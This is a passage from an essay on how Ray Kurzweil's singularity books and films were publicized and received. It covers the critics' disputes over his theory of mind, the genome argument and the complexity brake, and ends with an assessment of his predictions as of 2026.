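The interviews had a better chance of testing the book's claims. Kurzweil talks with 19 people, so this film has the direct exchanges that Rennie found lacking in *Transcendent Man*. The interviewees include Bill Joy, who had urged researchers to give up some dangerous technologies; the environmentalist Bill McKibben; Gershenfeld again; and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who had bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. But Kurzweil was also the screenwriter and a producer. The executive producer, Martine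 Rothblatt, was an interviewee and had helped check the book's science.

The deluxe edition's extra disc runs for 216 minutes and has longer conversations with seven of the interviewees: Dershowitz, Rothblatt, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, the nanotechnology theorists Eric Drexler and Robert Freitas, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief. Of the seven, Clarke comes closest to being a worrier. Joy, McKibben, Kapor and Gershenfeld are not among them.

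Moria's reviewer liked the ideas but thought the film close to "a self-congratulatory puff-piece", and found the scene in which Ramona discovers her love for Ray "ridiculously precious". He also objects that Kurzweil leaves out politics and business. Drug companies might sell longer life only to the rich, software firms might lock their machines to their own products, and governments that already collect everyone's messages might want to read brain implants too. Kurzweil's usual answer to the first concern, which he also gave Lyons, is that prices will fall until everyone can afford the technology. That works where sellers compete, but a company with a patent can keep its price high while its costs fall, so the answer depends on laws and markets that neither film examines.

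### Premieres and publicity

Kurzweil's film reached the public later than planned. In May 2009, Lyons expected it in theaters that year. On 1 June 2010, The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Is Near premieres at Breckenridge Festival of Film* announced a "world premiere" on 12 June. The next day, Nanowerk's *'The Singularity is Near' premieres at Breckenridge Film Festival* (2010) opened with the same sentence. Breckenridge was the official premiere, but Singularity Hub, a technology news site, had already reported on a showing in Sonoma, California, in April.

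The New York showing followed on 24 June, and the site advertised it twice. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near New York film premiere* (2010) gives the ticket price as $35, or $55 after 20 June. The full press release, The Kurzweil Library's *The World Technology Network and Time magazine presents the New York premiere* (2010), came a day later. It schedules a half-hour talk by Kurzweil on the law of accelerating returns before the film and 25 minutes of questions after it. Both notices record only the plan, so a report from after the event would be needed to support the alternative date of 1 July. Moviefone lists the theatrical release as 20 July 2012. The release brought the older book's title back to public attention at a useful time, less than four months before *How to Create a Mind* came out.

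The release for the New York premiere names two press contacts at KurzweilAI.net, Sarah Reed and Celia Black. Black also worked on the documentary. Tribeca Film Festival's *Transcendent Man* page lists her as a press contact in 2009, and the January 2011 announcement lists her as the contact for Ptolemy's company, with the same telephone number as in the KurzweilAI.net release. The two films were separate productions, but their shared publicist helps to explain why both releases refer to "the daring arguments" of the book and a "radically optimistic view" of the future. The release for Kurzweil's film makes stronger claims, describing intelligence "trillions of times more powerful" and saying that "we cure death", while Ptolemy's release says millions of times and mentions longer lives. The releases were issued seven months apart, but the earlier release gives Kurzweil a 20-year "track record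 of accurate predictions" and the later one gives him 25 years.

KurzweilAI.net advertised the documentary too. The Kurzweil Library's *Film Transcendent Man to screen in New York City* (2011) marks the February screening as sold out and refers readers to the film's website for others. The site also posted the opening paragraphs of reviews, including some criticism, with links to the originals. Its excerpt from *Variety* includes the wish that the film were less partisan, and in its excerpt from *The immortal ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, Rennie (2011) calls the film "too starstruck". But the Rennie excerpt stops after three paragraphs, well before he lists the scientific claims he doubts, so readers who didn't follow the link wouldn't have learned what he thought Kurzweil had got wrong.

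There is some evidence of the audience for *Transcendent Man*, which is rare in this material, but all of it comes from the producer, Felicia Ptolemy. Distributors turned the film down during the financial crisis, so the Ptolemys released it themselves. She reports that it was the second most popular documentary on iTunes for 13 weeks, and that over 100,000 people rated it on Netflix within 90 days. By her account, more than 500 theaters showed a live event about the film's ideas in August 2011, and DVD sales on Amazon rose 800 percent that day, though she doesn't give the starting figure. She also says she sold "thousands" of packages containing the DVD, a T-shirt, a poster and a book, and that books were also sold during the tour. She doesn't name the books, so it isn't certain that they included *The Singularity Is Near*.

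The library record lists KurzweilAI.net as the publisher of the 2012 DVD of Kurzweil's own film. The book's site sold the deluxe edition for $24.95. Its shop page, *Deluxe DVD*, lists the set as on back order until late August, which could mean strong demand or a small first pressing.

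## Reviews, reader comments and Kurzweil's replies to critics

The website for *The Singularity Is Near* quoted mostly admirers but included a few of their doubts. Its page *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* ends with a quote from Bill Joy, who disagrees with Kurzweil "on the balance of promise and peril" and wants more debate about the dangers. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought such a large vision would inevitably fail to convince sometimes, but was struck by how plausible it seemed.

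One of the longer endorsements comes from Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who also appears in *Transcendent Man*. The website's version ends at "the beginning of Utopia." Kelly's full review, from January 2006, also compares the book with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, an "upsetting" book that both fans and foes had to start from. The comparison isn't entirely a compliment, because Ehrlich had forecast famines on a scale that never came. The printed book includes the line about Ehrlich in its opening pages of praise, so the website's cut doesn't seem to be an attempt to hide it.

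John Walker's endorsement is also shorter than the original. On the website, Walker, who founded the software company Autodesk, admires Kurzweil's "adamantine intellectual integrity" and recommends the book. In his full review on his own site, Fourmilab, he also warns that the speculative physics may distract readers from the main argument. Kurzweil suggests, for example, that if our universe is a simulation, a Singularity would make it too interesting for anyone to switch off. Walker replies that a civilization computing at the physical limits might slow the simulation down until some "super-kid" shut it down for using too much computing power. He was teasing a book he liked, so the shortened quotation doesn't misrepresent him.

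The site for *How to Create a Mind* has a long press list, running from the Kirkus review of September 2012 to a magazine article by Kurzweil dated March–April 2013. Many items are interviews, and Kurzweil wrote several himself. The endorsements above the list are rather formulaic. Dean Kamen recommended both books with a sentence that begins "If you have ever wondered" and ends "read this book." *Prospect*'s March 2013 review, *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"*, made fun of a jacket "plastered with plaudits".

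Three prominent hostile reviews are missing from the press list: Gary Marcus's for *The New Yorker*, Christof Koch's in *Science* and Colin McGinn's in *The New York Review of Books*. Koch's and McGinn's may have come too late, since the last newspaper item is from 8 February 2013 and theirs appeared on 15 February and 21 March. But Marcus's was out by 15 November, two days after the book went on sale, when a blog post, *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), linked to it. The list includes items from that day and the next.

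That doesn't show that anyone left Marcus out on purpose, or that KurzweilAI.net ignored him. The December 2012 copy of its home page has no headline about his review, but it has only thirty headlines, from a month after the review, so a notice or reply could have appeared and been removed by then. The site did quote McGinn earlier. In its extract from McGinn (1999), *Hello, HAL*, he calls *The Age of Spiritual Machines* the best of three books on artificial intelligence, which would make him seem an admirer to anyone who knew him only from that extract.

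### The case against the theory of mind

The most detailed criticism is *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* by Gary Marcus (2012), a psychologist at New York University. He doesn't think the pattern recognition theory is new, because its hierarchy of strokes, letters and words closely resembles the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and a later system by the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. He also noticed that a passage about spindle cells, an unusual kind of neuron, is almost word for word the same as one in *The Singularity Is Near*.

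Marcus's main complaint is that Kurzweil never tested the theory. A scientist trained in computing would build a working model of it and compare the model's behavior with people's. Kurzweil instead describes a great deal of brain anatomy and says it fits the theory. He cites a paper that found a grid-like order in the brain's wiring, but an orderly brain needn't have the particular order he proposes. Marcus adds that the theory is too general to explain much, since rodents presumably recognize patterns in hierarchies too but don't talk.

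Marcus also argues that such systems work badly in practice. That summer Google had built one that ran on 16,000 processor cores and learned to recognize cats from ten million YouTube videos. On a test with 20,000 categories it scored "a dismal 15.8 per cent". That was still about 3,000 times better than chance, since guessing would get 0.005 percent. But Marcus was right that no such system could then understand language.

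Koch, a neuroscientist, attacked the biology. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* reprints long passages of his review, in which he says Kurzweil mistakes one brain structure for another and the input branches of neurons for their output fibers. These errors hurt Kurzweil's authority more than his thesis. A more important objection is that brains consist of hundreds of distinct cell types with elaborate wiring, not "billions of identical LEGO blocks", while Kurzweil's theory needs one module repeated 300 million times. Kurzweil could answer that different cells may still carry out the same procedure, but he would have to show that they do.

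The philosopher McGinn objected to language that treats parts of the brain as people. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013) quotes a passage complaining that even sober textbooks describe parts of the brain as processing information and sending messages. According to McGinn, only a person can recognize or understand something, so saying that neurons recognize patterns explains nothing, because it puts a little person, or homunculus, inside the head to do the recognizing.

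Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, disagreed in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*. He wrote that groups of neurons do recognize and understand things, although nobody knows how, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn answered that wings enable a bird to fly, but it is the bird that flies. If McGinn is right, Kurzweil has described recognition in the wrong words, but that wouldn't stop an engineer from building a hierarchy that recognizes letters of the alphabet. The objection is stronger against Kurzweil's further claim that such a machine would have a mind.

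Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the Singularity, read Marcus's review and interviewed him about it the following month (Danaylov 2012, *Gary Marcus on AI*).

### Whether anyone wants this future

KurzweilAI.net published criticism most readily when Kurzweil had written a reply. As early as December 2003, the site's *Planning A Head* reproduced his letter to *Scientific American*, whose editors had criticized his hopes for merging brains with machines. In February 2006, the site reprinted five writers' responses to his article in *The Futurist*, along with his reply to one of them, Richard Eckersley.

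Eckersley (2006), in *Techno-Utopia and Human Values*, asks why anyone would pursue the future Kurzweil describes, though he doesn't dispute Kurzweil's dates. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil champions, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. He argues that health and happiness come mostly from close relationships and a sense of meaning, and he doubts that people were miserable before they had technology. He also asks who decided that progress would continue until the universe was "at our fingertips", as Kurzweil had written.

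Kurzweil (2006), in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, answers that life two centuries ago was short and brutal. He says life expectancy was in the 30s "even ignoring infant mortality", and calls the early deaths of Schubert and Mozart typical. This is wrong, because the figures in his own article for *The Futurist*, about 35 years for Swedish women and 33 for men, are averages from birth, which infant deaths pull down. A Swede of that period who had reached 20 could expect to live to nearly 60. Eckersley had made the same point about infant deaths in the piece Kurzweil was answering.

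Kurzweil does better on relationships. The telephone and the internet serve the need for company that Eckersley thinks matters most, and they let people find others who share their interests. Eckersley partly agreed. In a letter that the site printed below his article, he reported that almost 70 percent of the young people in an earlier study saw science and technology as the best hope for the future. Their worry was about who would control it. They were almost twice as likely to expect governments to use new technology to watch people as to expect it to strengthen democracy. Kurzweil's reply describes electronic communication as democratizing but doesn't consider surveillance. (It ends with the remark that if Eckersley sticks to his philosophy he won't be around long enough to influence the debate.)

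### Kelly and the straight line

Kelly's praise was on the book's website, but by May 2006 he had also published a criticism of the book on The Technium, his online book in progress. Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary and technological milestones has logarithmic scales on both axes, and Kelly argued that a chart drawn this way always seems to show a singularity "just about now", whatever the year. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line, which stopped about thirty years short of the present, and got a strange result.

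Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argues that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and some technology can sustain the growth. He says the only point of the milestone charts is that change has sped up. This is a sound answer to Drum, but it amounts to conceding that the charts are not evidence for the ten-year doubling. Kurzweil also tells Kelly that the Singularity is not "a discrete event", and compares it to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

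### How much the genome limits the brain

The angriest dispute began in August 2010 with a press report of a talk by Kurzweil. He had argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so Kurzweil thinks it would compress to about 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. (He had told Kelly in 2006 that the compressed genome was 30 to 100 million bytes.)

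PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He says the genome is a set of molecular tools, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and their surroundings. His example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which by his reckoning would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. RHEB's function depends on other proteins, and biologists had to find that out by experiment.

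The 12-byte figure is a little unfair. The genome compresses so well because long stretches repeat, and a single gene would shrink much less. The 552 bases that specify RHEB take up 138 bytes at two bits each. But Myers's point still holds, since 138 bytes don't show what the protein does either.

Kurzweil replied that the report had misquoted him. He expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was making a narrower claim, that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that the brain is full of repetition. A module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex. (Two years later, in *How to Create a Mind*, the number for the neocortex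 was 300 million.)

Myers's rejoinder of 21 August, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compares Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and announcing an upper limit on the complexity of all the software that runs on it. Myers says a perfect copy of the chip wouldn't come with the game Halo. He also says repeated neurons aren't identical and that their differences matter.

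Kurzweil is partly right. If a process starts from a short set of instructions, then the instructions, the machinery that carries them out and any outside input together describe the result completely. The comparison with software therefore doesn't refute his argument, because a game comes from outside the chip and he had excluded what the brain learns. The genome also can't list the brain's connections one by one. Kurzweil's précis gives their number as 100 trillion, and at one byte each the list would be two million times the size of the compressed genome. Experience and rules of growth have to supply the rest.

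The limit is much less useful than he suggests, though. In nature, a living cell in a womb carries out the instructions through chemistry. An engineer starting from the same instructions would have to simulate all that chemistry, which is the difficulty Myers describes. A short answer can also be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination is hard to find for someone who doesn't know it.

In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella raised another objection, that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs sight to organize itself and the language areas need speech, so nobody can separate the innate design from the input as neatly as Kurzweil's argument requires. Novella thought Myers was too harsh but agreed with him more than with Kurzweil.

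The Kurzweil Library's copies of the 2006 exchanges have no reader comments apart from Eckersley's letter, but comments remain on the critics' blogs. Under Novella's post, one reader objected that Kurzweil had been talking about the processor and not the games. Another wrote that a perfect copy of a brain would be a different person and "the original would still die", which started a long argument about whether that matters. A reader calling himself "Brain 2045" posted nearly the same message twice under Myers's rejoinder, with links to lectures by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who expected to simulate a whole human brain within ten years. These commenters were reading Kurzweil's critics, so they may not resemble the audience of KurzweilAI.net.

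### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that progress slows as scientists study a natural system more deeply, because each discovery exposes further detail that needs more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. If it applies to the brain, our understanding of the brain won't grow as fast as computers and scanners improve.

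Kurzweil begins *Kurzweil responds* (2011) by saying that Allen seems not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and cites only the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. If so, Allen missed a good deal, but Kurzweil himself had put the essay online as an introduction, and the free chapters of the book left out most of his discussion of reverse-engineering. The Library's press collection includes only this opening complaint from the reply.

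A longer passage survives in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Ems" are emulations, or working copies, of whole brains. Allen had criticized the idea that engineers could simulate a brain without understanding it, and Kurzweil says this was never his plan. He wants researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect, and then to use the brain's methods in AI.

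This corrects Allen about the plan but doesn't answer his argument about the brake. If engineers need to understand the brain first, the date depends on how fast they come to understand it, and Kurzweil's curves measure computers and scanners. Koch later made the same point in his review, writing that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows "sublinearly". He cited basic questions about the cortex from 1962 that were still open fifty years later. (Koch was chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Allen had founded, so their views aren't entirely independent.) Myers had asked Kurzweil for a measure of how much people knew about the brain and how much they still needed to know. Novella added that some problems get harder as fast as the tools improve. He thought the human genome project, Kurzweil's favorite example, was unusual because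 its last tenth was no harder than its first.

### The disputes in 2026

AI has improved about as fast as Kurzweil hoped. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that the length of task the best systems could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching about an hour in March 2025. That length has grown a great deal since. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results don't establish whether machines will match people at everything by 2029, the date Kurzweil repeats in *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

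Little of this progress came from reverse-engineering the brain. Today's systems are artificial neural networks, an old idea loosely based on neurons, and they learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil had partly allowed for this, telling Kelly in 2006 that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms and that until very recently it had "not been a major source at all". But he still expected the principles of several hundred brain regions to be available within about twenty years, which has not happened.

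The critics were therefore mostly right about the brain, but the brain mattered less to AI than either side supposed. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but engineers avoided it by training systems whose workings they don't fully understand. Marcus's verdict that hierarchical pattern recognizers "still stink" is out of date, because large layered networks now handle language well. Their success doesn't show that the neocortex works as Kurzweil says. Myers had called protein folding an unsolved first step, and AI programs have since become very good at predicting protein shapes. But he correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

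Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology have held up much worse than his predictions about AI. In *The Futurist*, he expected its main breakthroughs around 2025 and thought its effects would be "wide spread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s. He meant machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, and billions of nanobots in the bloodstream and brain, neither of which exists. *The Singularity Is Far*, a skeptical review of the 2005 book by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, grouped nanobots, superintelligent AI and uploaded minds together as things that might be possible in a century. They have turned out to be separate problems. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to arrive first and help produce strong AI, but the reverse order, which he also considered, now looks more likely.
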